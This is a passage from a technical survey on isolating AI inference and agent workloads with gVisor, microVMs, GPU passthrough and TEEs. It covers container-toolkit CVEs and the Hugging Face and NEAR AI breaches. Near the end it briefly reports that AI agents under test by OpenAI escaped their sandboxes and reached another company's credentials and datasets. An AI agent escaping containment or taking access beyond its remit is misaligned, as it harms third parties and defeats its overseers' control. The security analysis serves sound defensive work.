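These providers can avoid much of the start-up work by saving a running sandbox to disk and restoring it later. In November 2026, gVisor's developers reported restoring a 2 GiB sandbox from a slow disk in 939 milliseconds, down from 5,106 milliseconds in their earlier version. When the saved files were already in the host's memory, restoring took 71 milliseconds, down from 651. Both comparisons are between versions of gVisor, so they don't show how it compares with an ordinary container.

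Some older results are worse for gVisor. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a rival sandbox called Edera, found that copying memory was noticeably slower under gVisor than under most of the alternatives. This is surprising, since copying memory needs few system calls. One possible reason is that the Sentry also has to intervene when a program first accesses a new region of memory. Edera's documentation cites a 2019 study in which system calls took 2 to 11 times as long under gVisor, but notes that Systrap has since replaced the slower method that gVisor used by default to intercept them.

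There seems to be no published test of GPU inference under gVisor. gVisor's GPU guide calls the overhead "negligible", and gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* claims "near-native performance", but neither gives a figure. The reasoning about shared memory makes a small overhead plausible once a model is loaded. An operator who wants to know the overhead for, say, vLLM on an H100 will have to measure it, and should time start-up separately from response generation.

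### Which programs work

gVisor can only run programs that use the parts of Linux its developers have rewritten. gVisor's *Applications* page says that there will always be missing features and bugs, and that the only real way to find out whether a program works is to try it.

Tencent uses gVisor to train AI agents, which run code in sandboxes and learn from the results. It starts millions of these sandboxes a day. In April 2026, three of its engineers reported on gVisor's blog that they had run 74,379 test cases both in ordinary containers and under gVisor. Only 86.78% passed in ordinary containers, because many of the tests were faulty. Under gVisor, 85.18% passed at first and 86.91% after the engineers fixed the problems they found. The final difference between gVisor and ordinary containers is small enough to be chance.

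A few bugs caused many of the failures, so the average hides some serious problems. In one collection of 7,046 cases, the pass rate before the fixes was 20.49% under gVisor, compared with 27.73% in ordinary containers. Another bug made the terminal program tmux use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. All of these tests ran on CPUs, so they don't show whether a GPU program will work.

gVisor's developers tested Ollama 0.31.1 and list it as compatible. Docker works only partially inside the sandbox.

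### GPU models and driver versions

gVisor's GPU support began as a demonstration. Perot (2023), in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, generated images on an NVIDIA T4 and warned that only some PyTorch programs worked, with specific driver versions. He argued that the overhead should be small but did not publish any timings.

Support is much broader now. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* documents what customers can use on GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service:

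| Status under gVisor on GKE | NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|
| Generally available | H100, A100, L4, T4 |
| Preview | GB200, B200, H200, RTX PRO 6000 |
| Not supported, and not planned | V100, P100 |

The newest and fastest chips are thus still in preview. GKE's sandbox also runs only CUDA programs and doesn't support every GPU feature. Google gives the example of RDMA, which lets machines read each other's memory directly. Large models that span several machines often rely on it for speed. Google says it may add such features case by case. It also advises customers not to let several sandboxed workloads take turns on one GPU, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them.

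Driver versions are probably the biggest operational burden. nvproxy accepts only versions that its developers have added. As of May 2024, they added a driver when Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) adopted it and dropped it when GKE did, so operators on other clouds had to follow GKE's schedule. In October 2024, in a GitHub discussion started by the user cweld510, a gVisor developer recommended NVIDIA's latest driver series, R565. Twelve weeks later, another user reported that the newest driver gVisor supported was still 560.35.03.

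This lag conflicts with the developers' advice to install driver updates promptly. If gVisor doesn't yet support the NVIDIA driver version that fixes a serious flaw, the operator can either keep the sandbox with the flawed driver or install the fix and stop using the sandbox for GPU work. This is less of a problem on GKE, because Google makes sure that the latest and default drivers for each GKE version work with gVisor.

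People also have to add new commands by hand. In April 2026, *Adds device, ioctls, and new CapProfiling capability* (luiscape, 2026) proposed support for NVIDIA's tools for measuring GPU performance. Such measurements can reveal what another container on the same GPU is doing, so the new commands would stay off unless an operator enabled them. A gVisor developer reviewed the proposal over several rounds, and an automated check then failed because the code referred to a set of parameters that doesn't exist in NVIDIA's driver. Adding commands this carefully keeps the approved list short, but users of a new GPU feature may have to wait for it.

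GPU users also have less choice about how gVisor intercepts system calls. Besides Systrap, gVisor can use KVM, the part of Linux that supports virtual machines. But nixprime explains in *Allow nvproxy to be enabled on platform/kvm* that CUDA programs need certain memory at fixed addresses, which the Sentry may already be using under KVM.

### Who uses gVisor

Google built gVisor for its own services and runs millions of sandboxes a day, according to gVisor's list of users. Those services include Cloud Run and App Engine, which run customers' code. The same list quotes many other companies. Anthropic uses gVisor to contain the code that Claude runs in its chat app and has called it "dependable". OpenAI uses it for "some higher-risk tasks", such as running code. Snowflake and DigitalOcean use it to run code that their customers upload.

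Most of these companies use gVisor to contain code written by customers or models, which is different from sandboxing the inference server itself. The clearest evidence of gVisor being used for GPU work comes from smaller cloud providers. Modal says it runs its customers' jobs under gVisor, and Beam combines gVisor with GPUs in its sandboxes for AI agents. Cerebrium's *Reducing GPU Cold Starts with Memory Snapshots* describes a modified gVisor component that restores saved GPU programs when a container starts. Northflank uses gVisor for GPU work when the underlying machines can't run a virtual machine inside another one, which suggests it prefers virtual machines where they are available.

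In October 2026, gVisor's developers announced that they were donating it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the industry body that also oversees Kubernetes, and changing its governance. This could give other cloud providers more say in which drivers gVisor supports and how soon.

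## Running AI workloads in Kata Containers and microVMs

A virtual machine (VM) gives a program its own operating-system kernel and uses the processor to isolate that kernel from the host's. gVisor also adds a second kernel, but its GPU commands reach NVIDIA's driver on the host. A VM that has a GPU to itself can run the driver inside the VM. An attacker who exploits a driver flaw then controls only the VM's kernel and must still escape the VM to reach the host.

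Kata Containers is open-source software that runs ordinary containers inside small VMs. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) built for its Lambda service, creates even smaller ones, known as microVMs.

### How a virtual machine contains a program

*Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) describes how Linux usually runs VMs. KVM, part of the host kernel, lets the processor run VMs. A monitor program such as QEMU runs as an ordinary process on the host and emulates the devices a VM needs. The guest kernel handles system calls from programs inside the VM.

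The processor enforces the memory boundary with two sets of tables. The guest kernel controls the first set, which translates a program's addresses into addresses the guest treats as physical. The host controls the second set, which translates those into real physical addresses. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel of a VM with 4 GB of memory could rewrite the first set to point at the 6 GB mark. But the second set has no entry for that address, so the processor blocks the access and returns control to the host.

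The guest also needs a disk and a network connection. To use them, it places requests in shared memory, and the monitor carries them out on the host. Because the guest may be hostile, a flaw in how the monitor handles these requests could let an attacker escape the VM. MicroVMs reduce this risk by emulating very few devices (Firecracker's developers list only five).

Even a small monitor can have bugs. The release notes for Firecracker 1.16.0 describe one in an optional device that adds and removes guest memory. In some cases, a guest could still reach memory that Firecracker treated as freed. The monitor had not updated the host's record of the guest's memory, so the processor was still enforcing the old boundary.

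### From a Kubernetes request to a running container

On an ordinary Kubernetes machine, a program called containerd downloads a container's image and passes it to another program, runc. This sets up the container's restricted view of files and network, then starts its process on the host kernel. Kata Containers' documentation shows how Kata replaces runc:

1. A user asks Kubernetes for a pod, a group of containers that run together, and adds the line `runtimeClassName: kata-qemu`.
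2. On the machine that will run the pod, containerd downloads the image and calls Kata's runtime.
3. Kata starts QEMU, which boots a VM with its own Linux kernel.
4. The Kata agent, a small program inside the VM, receives Kata's instructions and starts the container's process there.

Kata can run existing container images without changes. According to Red Hat, which includes Kata in OpenShift, Kata creates one VM per pod and runs all of the pod's containers in it. Those containers share the guest kernel, so an operator who wants a VM boundary between an inference server and a proxy that holds credentials should put them in separate pods.

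According to its website, Kata Containers needs either a physical machine or a cloud VM that can run other VMs inside it. Many rented machines don't meet this requirement, so gVisor is easier to adopt.

### Handing a GPU to a virtual machine

A monitor can emulate a disk easily enough, but not a modern GPU at useful speed. The usual solution is GPU passthrough, in which the host gives up a physical GPU and lets one VM control it directly:

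1. The operator turns on the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach.
2. Any programs on the host that are using the GPU release it, and the host's NVIDIA driver detaches.
3. The host attaches the GPU to `vfio-pci`, a driver that leaves the card's operation to whoever receives it.
4. The monitor assigns the GPU to the VM, and the host gives the IOMMU a map of the VM's memory.
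5. The guest kernel detects the GPU and loads its own copy of NVIDIA's driver.

The IOMMU matters because a GPU can access main memory directly. Suppose a VM's 64 GB of memory occupies host addresses from 100 GB to 164 GB. If the guest programs the GPU to write at 2 GB, the IOMMU redirects the write to 102 GB. If malicious code in the guest programs the GPU to write at 70 GB, the IOMMU finds no entry for that address and blocks the write.

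The IOMMU cannot always tell neighbouring devices apart, so Linux puts those devices in one group. In the example in the Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO*, two devices sit behind the same bridge, and the operator must detach both from the host before passing either through. The passthrough guide for Cloud Hypervisor, another virtual machine monitor, warns that giving a VM only part of a group can cause functional and security problems (copy mirrored on git.phyllo.me).

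Software on the host can also interfere with GPU passthrough. Kubernetes SIGs' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* describes a Kubernetes driver that automatically moves NVIDIA GPUs to `vfio-pci` and, since version 0.4.0, turns off a setting that keeps the GPU in use. The driver's developers still recommend disabling NVIDIA's monitoring service, because it may also keep the GPU in use.

The engineer Landon Clipp ran into several more problems while building a service that uses Kata and QEMU to run different customers' containers on the same GPU servers. In an interview with KubeFM, *GPU Containers as a Service* (2026), he explains that NVIDIA's standard Kubernetes tools expect a driver on the host. With passthrough there isn't one, so he had to find the GPUs by scanning the machine's hardware layout. Large servers also connect their GPUs through NVLink, a fast network separate from the main system.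 Assigning the GPUs to different VMs doesn't divide that network between customers, so he used a trusted VM to do it.

### Why Firecracker mostly runs work without GPUs

GPUs connect to a computer through PCI, the standard connection for expansion cards. Firecracker's developers left out PCI and GPU support to save memory and start-up time, which suits short jobs on CPUs.

Passthrough would also remove some of Firecracker's advantages. Because a GPU may access a guest's memory at any moment, the host generally has to keep all of that memory in place from the start and can't save space by supplying it only as the guest uses it. Saving a running VM to disk and restoring it later becomes much harder, because the GPU has its own memory and internal state.

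Firecracker 1.13.0 added optional PCI support, but only for its existing emulated devices, such as disks and network cards. Version 1.16.0 added a preview feature that lets operators add and remove some of these devices while a VM is running. Neither change lets a guest use a physical GPU.

Nitro Sandboxes, which AWS launched in November 2026, runs each Kubernetes pod in its own Firecracker microVM when the user adds one line to the pod's settings. It also doesn't allow GPU passthrough, according to AWS documentation cited in InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026).

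InfoQ's *AWS Lambda Now Runs GPU Inference with 48 Concurrent Invocations* (2026) describes a version of AWS Lambda that runs on rented GPU machines, with ready-made images for vLLM and SGLang. Up to 48 requests at a time share one loaded model, so no VM boundary separates them.

### QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor

QEMU is the better choice for operators who want documented GPU passthrough. The Kata Containers 4.4.0 documentation includes a guide to using NVIDIA GPUs with QEMU, and Clipp's service uses the same combination. But QEMU supports far more devices than an inference server needs, and most of its code is in C, which is not memory-safe.

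QEMU also has a "microvm" mode, described in its documentation as a minimal design for short-lived guests. This mode has no PCI by default. Depot's *The differences between QEMU microvm and Cloud Hypervisor* explains that users have been able to add PCI since QEMU 5.2, and that passthrough doesn't work without it. An operator who chooses QEMU for a GPU will normally use one of its fuller modes.

Cloud Hypervisor supports passthrough and is written in Rust, a memory-safe language. It began at Intel and is now a Linux Foundation project, according to Phoronix's *Cloud Hypervisor 38 Brings Extended CPU Affinity, Improved VFIO Device Support*. It can let several NVIDIA GPUs in one VM exchange data over PCI without copying it through main memory, which reduces delays when a model spans several cards. Kata 4.4.0 raised the limit for Cloud Hypervisor guests to 512 virtual processors, so VM size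 is unlikely to be an obstacle.

Cloud Hypervisor is worth trying for untrusted code because it is smaller and written in a safer language. Operators should first check that it works with their exact GPU and server, because a monitor that supports passthrough may still fail with a particular combination.

### Sharing one GPU

Passthrough gives one VM the whole GPU, as OpenStack's *Attaching physical PCI devices to guests* explains. This is expensive if a tenant has a small model or few requests. Operators can divide a GPU in several ways, which differ greatly in how well they separate tenants.

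| Method | How it divides the GPU | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Workloads take turns on the whole GPU | No guaranteed separation; a busy workload can slow the others |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | The hardware splits the card into fixed parts | Each part has its own memory, cache and computing units |
| Virtual GPU (vGPU) | NVIDIA's software presents one card to several VMs as separate GPUs | Each VM has its own share of memory; VMs may take turns computing or each use a MIG part |
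| Software quotas | A library in each container intercepts GPU calls and enforces limits | Memory and computing limits, as long as programs go through the library |

MIG offers the strongest separation between workloads on a card, but only some data-centre and workstation GPUs have it, and the partition sizes are fixed. An A100 with 40 GB of memory can hold seven 5 GB partitions. A model with 3 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 6 GB, so it needs a 10 GB partition, and the card can hold at most four of those.

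MIG alone does not separate the software above the GPU, so two ordinary containers using different MIG parts still share the host's kernel and NVIDIA driver. An operator can combine MIG with vGPU to give each VM its own part of the card, but the host then runs NVIDIA's software to manage the sharing, which again exposes part of the vendor's code to the guests. Virtuozzo's *Attaching host devices to virtual machines* also distinguishes between assigning a whole card and dividing its memory among VMs.

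A newer option is virtio-nvgpu, a project from the company Nestri that lets VMs share an NVIDIA GPU without passthrough. Linuxiac's *virtio-nvgpu Brings Shared NVIDIA GPU Access to Linux KVM Guests* (September 2026) covers the project. Nestri still labels it experimental on its *virtio-nvgpu* page, so it is too early to rely on it to separate hostile tenants.

### Measuring the cost of sharing

In *GPU-Virt-Bench*, VG and PS (2025) tested two software quota systems on an A100: HAMi-core, an established open-source project, and BUD-FCSP, their own modification of it. They ran each test 100 times by default, after 10 warm-up runs, and measured interference with up to four tenants.

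| Measurement | No sharing software | HAMi-core | BUD-FCSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to submit a small GPU task | 4.2 µs | 15.3 µs | 8.7 µs |
| Throughput lost | 0% | 18.5% | 9.2% |
| Slowdown from a busy neighbour | Not given | 24.3% | 12.1% |
| Fairness among four tenants (1 is equal) | Not given | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The fairness score is the square of the tenants' total throughput, divided by the number of tenants times the sum of their squared throughputs. If three tenants each process 10 requests a second and the fourth processes 5, the score is 35² ÷ (4 × 325), or 0.94. In the same example, HAMi-core's score of 0.87 would mean that the fourth tenant processed fewer than 3 requests a second. The score can therefore look close to perfect even when one tenant gets very poor service.

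VG and PS combined 56 measurements into an overall score relative to MIG. HAMi-core scored 72.0% and BUD-FCSP 85.2%. They estimated MIG's results from NVIDIA's specifications and published tests instead of running it, then set its score to 100%. They used artificial workloads that imitate a language model, so the numbers may not apply to a real server such as vLLM.

The overall score does not indicate how secure a system is either, because a GPU with no sharing software also scored 100%. Both quota systems passed a test of whether one container could see data that another had written to GPU memory. That is reassuring for ordinary programs, but the test did not include a malicious tenant trying to bypass the intercepting library, which runs inside the tenant's own container. VG and PS themselves recommend MIG where strict isolation is necessary.

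### Start-up time and memory

Published start-up times for VMs differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because people time different things.

| System | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | Complete container start | 0.57 s |
| gVisor | Complete container start | 0.68 s |
| Kata | Complete container start | 1.9 s |
| Firecracker | Complete container start | 2.4 s |
| Firecracker, developers' figure | VM boot | Under 0.125 s |
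| Kata 4.0, developers' figure | Launch from a prepared template | Under 0.1 s |

The first four figures come from *Goldilocks Isolation*, the paper on Edera. Its tests still seem useful because they measure the user's full wait, and Edera started more slowly than Docker and gVisor. The tests ran Kata with Dragonball, a monitor built for containers, so results with QEMU may differ. The last figure comes from Price (2026), in *Open Source for the AI Era*, an announcement of conference talks about Kata. A template saves work by reusing a VM that has already started, so it helps most when an operator launches many identical sandboxes.

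GPUs can make VMs much slower to start. Clipp reported that his VMs with eight GPUs at first took more than 30 minutes to boot. He cut this to minutes by upgrading the kernel, attaching the GPUs before the VM started and using a newer Linux interface for managing the IOMMU. This is one engineer's experience on particular servers, but it shows that boot times for small VMs don't predict those for large GPU machines.

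Firecracker's developers say its memory overhead is below 5 MiB per VM, so 1,000 VMs would add less than 5 GiB. That overhead covers only the virtual machine monitor, and each guest's kernel and programs need additional memory. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that Kata's VMs use more resources than Docker containers, which can share one kernel.

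A VM usually adds less overhead once it is running. In the *Goldilocks Isolation* tests, Kata's memory speed was close to Docker's, while Firecracker's was lower. With passthrough, the guest's driver controls the GPU directly, and Ghaf's *x86 GPU Passthrough with Qemu* describes the performance as near-native. That is plausible for a model on one GPU, but operators running a model across several GPUs should test whether the GPUs can still exchange data directly.

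### Who runs AI workloads in virtual machines

AWS is the largest user of microVMs for which figures are available. According to its website, Firecracker powers more than 15 trillion Lambda function calls a month, though most probably don't involve AI. AWS also sells Lambda MicroVMs, a service intended partly for AI agents. It can suspend a VM and keep its memory and files for up to eight hours, so an agent can stop while it waits for a person and then continue where it left off.

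Kata's developers are also designing for agents. Version 4.0 has a new runtime written in Rust, and Price describes it as "Built for the Agent Era". Firecracker's lack of GPU support is less of a problem for an agent's tools, which often run on CPUs while the model runs elsewhere.

There is less public evidence about GPU inference. Clipp's service is one example, and he considers inference its best use because customers can supply a container without managing the servers. Google already offers gVisor on several GPU models, so Clipp overstates the problem when he argues that gVisor does not work for GPUs because Google must update it for every driver release.

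Some organisations use KubeVirt to run full VMs alongside containers under Kubernetes. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (2026) gave KubeVirt its highest maturity status in November 2026 and said that organisations were using it to run VMs, containers and AI workloads on one platform. This suggests that the tools are mature, but it does not show how many of those AI workloads use VMs for security.

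### Choosing a boundary for three jobs

The choice depends on what the attacker controls and whether the job needs a GPU.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Kata VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that answers system calls | Host's | gVisor's | Guest's |
| NVIDIA driver the workload can reach | Host's | Host's, through a filter | Guest's, with passthrough |
| Main practical limit | Shared kernel | Missing features and supported driver versions | Needs a physical machine or nested VMs |

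Suppose a company scans 10,000 untrusted model files it has downloaded, each in a new sandbox. An ordinary container is a poor choice because the files may be hostile and the scanner may have bugs. Scanning needs no GPU, so either gVisor or a microVM would work. Based on the figures in *Goldilocks Isolation*, gVisor saves about 1.2 seconds per file compared with Kata, or 3.4 hours if the scans run one after another.

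The files' size could reverse that advantage. In the earlier example, gVisor added 3.2 seconds to reading a 16 GB model. Kata also has to get the file into its VM, so the company should time both with its own files. If the times are similar, the choice depends on the machines and the job. gVisor is simpler on rented machines, while a VM gives stronger separation for jobs that load the model instead of just inspecting it. Either way, the sandbox should have no credentials or network access.

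**Serving one tenant's model on a whole GPU.** If the tenant can supply code as well as a model, Kata with passthrough fits best, because the tenant needs the whole GPU anyway and the driver their code can attack is in their own VM. An extra second or two at start-up matters little for a server that runs all day. gVisor is a reasonable alternative where Kata can't run, provided it supports the GPU and a fully patched driver. An ordinary container may be enough for a company's own trusted model on a machine with no other tenants.

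If many small tenants only send prompts to the same model, one inference server can handle them all. A VM around that server will protect the host, but it won't protect the tenants from each other, as the mixed-up greetings to Alice and Bob showed. An operator who can't accept that risk needs a separate server for each tenant.

Tenants who bring their own code or models also need separate sandboxes. On a suitable GPU, giving each tenant a VM with its own MIG partition provides the strongest isolation, but an A100 supports at most seven partitions. Time-slicing would fit more tenants on the card but isolate them much less.

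Tenants who don't need a GPU are much cheaper to separate. Nitro Sandboxes allows up to five microVMs per virtual processor, so a machine with 64 virtual processors could hold 320. But on machines whose processor cores each run two threads, users get only half the computing power, presumably because AWS keeps different sandboxes from sharing a core.

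## What a sandbox leaves exposed

gVisor and virtual machines limit what a program can do to the host's kernel. They don't fix flaws in the tools that set up the sandbox, and they leave the program with whatever credentials, network connections and user data it needs for its work.

### The software that connects containers to GPUs

A container can't use an NVIDIA GPU until another program connects it to the driver. That program is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs on the host with full privileges and adds the GPU's device files and NVIDIA's libraries to each new container. Wiz explains that the toolkit does this while the container is starting, before many of the usual restrictions apply. The toolkit also has to handle files from the container's image, which the customer supplies on a shared GPU service.

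Wiz found the first of two serious flaws, CVE-2024-0132, in 2024. The toolkit checked where certain files in the image were before attaching them to the container. A malicious image could change the files' location between these two steps, causing the toolkit to attach the host's files instead. Wiz used this to take full control of the host. Wiz also found that several cloud providers were vulnerable, and at some of them an attacker could have taken over a Kubernetes cluster that several customers shared.

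NVIDIA released a fix in version 1.16.2 on September 25, 2024, which was 26 days after the report, according to The Stack. NVIDIA's response team then found that the fix was incomplete. The remaining vulnerability was assigned CVE-2025-23359, and version 1.17.4 fixed both it and the original.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, involved a hook, a small program that runs at a set point while a container starts. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that this hook ran with full privileges on the host but took some of its settings from the container's image. Whoever built the image could therefore run their own code with those privileges. The toolkit should have discarded those settings before starting the hook. Wiz reported the flaw in May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, and NVIDIA published its advisory in July.

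Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed the flaw, and operators who couldn't upgrade could turn the hook off. Sources disagree about whether version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's software for managing GPUs under Kubernetes, is fixed. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* lists it as fixed, but Wiz lists it as affected, so operators should check which toolkit version they have.

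Both flaws scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates the second as "Important" rather than "Critical", because an attacker must already be able to run code in a container. The lower rating makes sense for a company that runs only its own images, but on a service that rents out GPUs, every customer can run code in a container.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a third flaw, which appeared in July 2026 and is another gap between checking something and using it. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.19.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rates its severity at 8.5. More flaws of this kind seem likely as long as a privileged program has to handle files that an attacker controls.

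The Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way to describe the devices a container needs, bypassed the code behind CVE-2024-0132. It also avoided CVE-2025-23266, but only with toolkit version 1.17.5 or later. gVisor did not stop CVE-2024-0132, because the toolkit ran on the host, outside the sandbox. Running the toolkit inside a virtual machine can limit the damage, because an attacker who escapes the container is still inside the VM. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier of this kind for any service with several customers.

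VMs also depend on software outside the boundary. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw in the host kernel's networking code, which handles the packets a VM sends. Paulos Yibelo, a researcher at the security company pwn.ai, used it to read host memory, about 32 bytes per packet, from inside a live Firecracker microVM at the cloud company Vercel. On his own machines, he also took control of the host. Nobody has reported a real attack, and Linux's developers have released a fix, but the operator has to install it on the host because updating only the VMs doesn't remove the flaw.

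### How a model file led to Hugging Face's credentials

In 2024, Wiz tested how well Hugging Face isolated customers from one another on its Inference API, a service that lets people try models from the hub. Wiz reports that its researchers copied GPT-2, hid code in its pickle file, uploaded it as a private model and sent it a request. The service loaded the file and ran the code. Hugging Face scanned pickle files for such code, but the service still ran files marked as dangerous because many users relied on the format.

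A service that accepts pickle files has to expect hostile code, so the more serious problem was what that code could reach. The container ran on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. Machines in Amazon's cloud get credentials from a metadata service, a web address that answers only local requests. The container could also use this address to get its host machine's credentials. Wiz used them to gain the machine's rights in the Kubernetes cluster, then listed the other workloads and read stored secrets. An attacker might have used those secrets to reach other customers' models.

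A stronger sandbox would probably not have prevented this, because programs routinely request web addresses. gVisor or a VM would have passed the request on unless a network rule blocked it. Wiz recommended a newer version of the metadata service with a limit on how many network steps its replies can travel. With a limit of one, a reply reaches the machine but expires before it gets to a container.

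Wiz found a separate problem in Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts users' apps. The running apps were well isolated, but the process that built them could write to a registry that stored many customers' container images, so Wiz could have replaced any of those images.

TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues* covers the company's response. Wiz says Hugging Face also adopted Wiz's own products to find misconfigurations and known vulnerabilities, and was undergoing its annual penetration test.

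Hugging Face has had two intrusions since. In May 2024, it detected unauthorised access to secrets users had stored in Spaces (Gülen, 2024, *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*). The company revoked the affected tokens and urged users to switch to ones with narrower permissions, according to BeyondMachines' *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets*.

The second intrusion, in July 2026, began with a malicious dataset in Hugging Face's data-processing pipeline, according to *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (Mitchell, 2026). *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that the intruders were AI agents OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agents reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but that the company found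 no evidence of tampering with public models. As in Wiz's test, the intrusion started with a file from outside and led to access to credentials.

Other hosting services may have similar weaknesses. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) warns that untrusted developers build many of the apps on model hubs and that the apps are often poorly isolated from one another.

### Limiting what a hijacked program can reach

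**Outbound-traffic rules** control which connections a program can open. An inference server mainly answers incoming connections, so it may need to open very few once it has loaded its weights. The operator can then block outbound connections to all but a short list of destinations. The operator has to enforce these rules outside the sandbox, where an attacker inside it cannot change them. A server that fetches images from URLs in users' requests needs much wider access, which is a good reason to have the app send the image data instead of a URL.

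Blocking the metadata address would have stopped Wiz's first route into Hugging Face's cluster, but it would not have solved the registry problem, because the build process still needed access to a registry to store its images. Every permitted destination also becomes part of the sandbox's boundary, so a flaw in one can provide a way out. OpenAI reported that its agents escaped their sandboxes in July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal software repository.

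**Short-lived, narrow credentials** limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key. Suppose an inference server downloads its weights from cloud storage when it starts. It could use a permanent key to the company's whole storage account, or a key that can read one folder for 15 minutes. An attacker who breaks in a week later could use the permanent key to copy everything in the account, but the 15-minute key would have expired. If the server can request new keys at any time, though, so can an attacker who controls it, so the operator needs to limit what the keys allow as well as how long they last. For the Hugging Face registry, this would have meant giving each build a key that could write only that customer's images.

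Gateways are harder to protect this way because they need working provider keys all day. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders exploited LiteLLM gateways, harvested credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Spending limits at the provider can at least cap the cost of a stolen key.

**Non-root processes** run without the administrator's privileges. An attacker who takes one over can't change most system files or settings, and some ways of escaping a container no longer work. But running as non-root would not have stopped CVE-2025-23266, because the attacker's code ran inside NVIDIA's privileged hook.

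**Separate cloud accounts** limit the damage when the other measures fail. Credentials for one account give no access to another unless somebody has granted it. A company could run untrusted models in one account and keep customer records in another. Tools that work across both accounts, such as deployment and monitoring systems, are the weak points because they often hold credentials for each.

### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

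None of these measures protects users' data from whoever controls the host. An ordinary VM protects the host from its guest, but the host can still read the guest's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to prevent the machine's owner and operator from reading the memory inside it. Intel's TDX protects a whole VM this way, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU.

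A user can't see from outside whether a provider is really using a TEE, or what software is running inside it. Remote attestation lets them check. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) describes how AI providers use it. In a typical design:

1. The provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the finished program. Changing even one byte of the program would change the fingerprint.
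2. When the protected machine starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it loads. It signs a certificate containing this fingerprint and the machine's public encryption key.
3. The user's app checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and compares the two fingerprints.
4. If they match, the app encrypts the prompt with the machine's key, and only the software inside the TEE can decrypt it.

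If the provider replaced the program with a version that saved every prompt, the fingerprint would no longer match and the app would refuse to send anything. A valid attestation therefore proves which software started on a genuine protected machine, but not that the software is free of flaws, that its settings are sensible, or that nobody has taken it over since.

### The NEAR AI breach

NEAR AI sells private inference inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). In November 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, which ran inside the TEE, and gained control of one inference server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the attacker could have watched requests on that server on November 8, including those sent in confidential mode. The TEE worked as designed, but the attacker was inside it, where the server has to decrypt prompts to answer them.

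The attacker then moved from the inference server to other systems. NEAR AI confirmed these losses:

- Account details for about 100 users of Private Chat, a discontinued product. These were names and email addresses, plus plan and balance information for some.
- Chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that ran outside the TEE.
- Two customers' API keys, which were visible in logs.

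NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had read stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files. It revoked all active sessions and administrator credentials, replaced the agents' tokens, took Private Chat offline and installed a fix on every inference server. It also replaced its remaining credentials and contacted the users whose accounts or agents it knew the attacker had accessed.

The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that, as of November 10, NEAR AI had not given a CVE number, named the affected SGLang versions or said whether SGLang's developers had released a fix. NEAR AI also had not said whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server, or whether they included users of Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which runs some of its chats on NEAR AI's protected machines.

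Miller later explained part of what happened. SGLang has an administrative route that can turn the data it receives into running code, so operators are supposed to protect it with a password. NEAR AI had never set one. It relied on its own proxy to block outsiders from the route, but a bug in the proxy let the attacker's request through. By this account, NEAR AI's configuration contributed as much to the breach as SGLang did. The usual protections for an inference server, a password and a strict allowlist of routes, could probably have prevented it. Tighter network rules and narrower credentials might also have kept the attacker from reaching the other systems.

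Because NEAR AI publishes its code and configuration, outsiders could have spotted the problem first. A company called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, noted in August that the administrative routes needed no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. It missed the route that could run code and the bug in the proxy. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this kind of software, from 2025, and of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covers it. Attestation lets users confirm that they are getting the published code, but someone still has to examine that code carefully.

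Miller describes two other ways that TEEs have failed to protect users. Phala, another provider, had a breach on a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Venice, which resells private inference, had a design flaw outside the TEE. The key for encrypting each answer was sent in a part of the message that Venice's server could change. Anyone who controlled that server could have substituted their own key and read the answers.

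### Which boundary stops which attacker

Each of these boundaries is designed to stop an attacker in a particular place. The table applies when the operator has patched the software that enforces the boundary.

| Where the attacker is | What can stop them | What does not stop them |
|---|---|---|
| In a container, attacking the host's kernel | gVisor or a VM | An ordinary container |
| Supplying an image that exploits the GPU toolkit | A VM with the toolkit inside it | An ordinary container; gVisor, in the case of CVE-2024-0132 |
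| In any sandbox, looking for credentials or other systems | Outbound-traffic rules, narrow credentials and separate accounts | gVisor, a VM or a TEE alone |
| In control of the host, reading a customer's data | A TEE, if the customer's app checks the attestation | A container, gVisor or an ordinary VM |
| Between the user and the TEE, in a gateway | Encryption that also protects the keys for the answers | A TEE alone |
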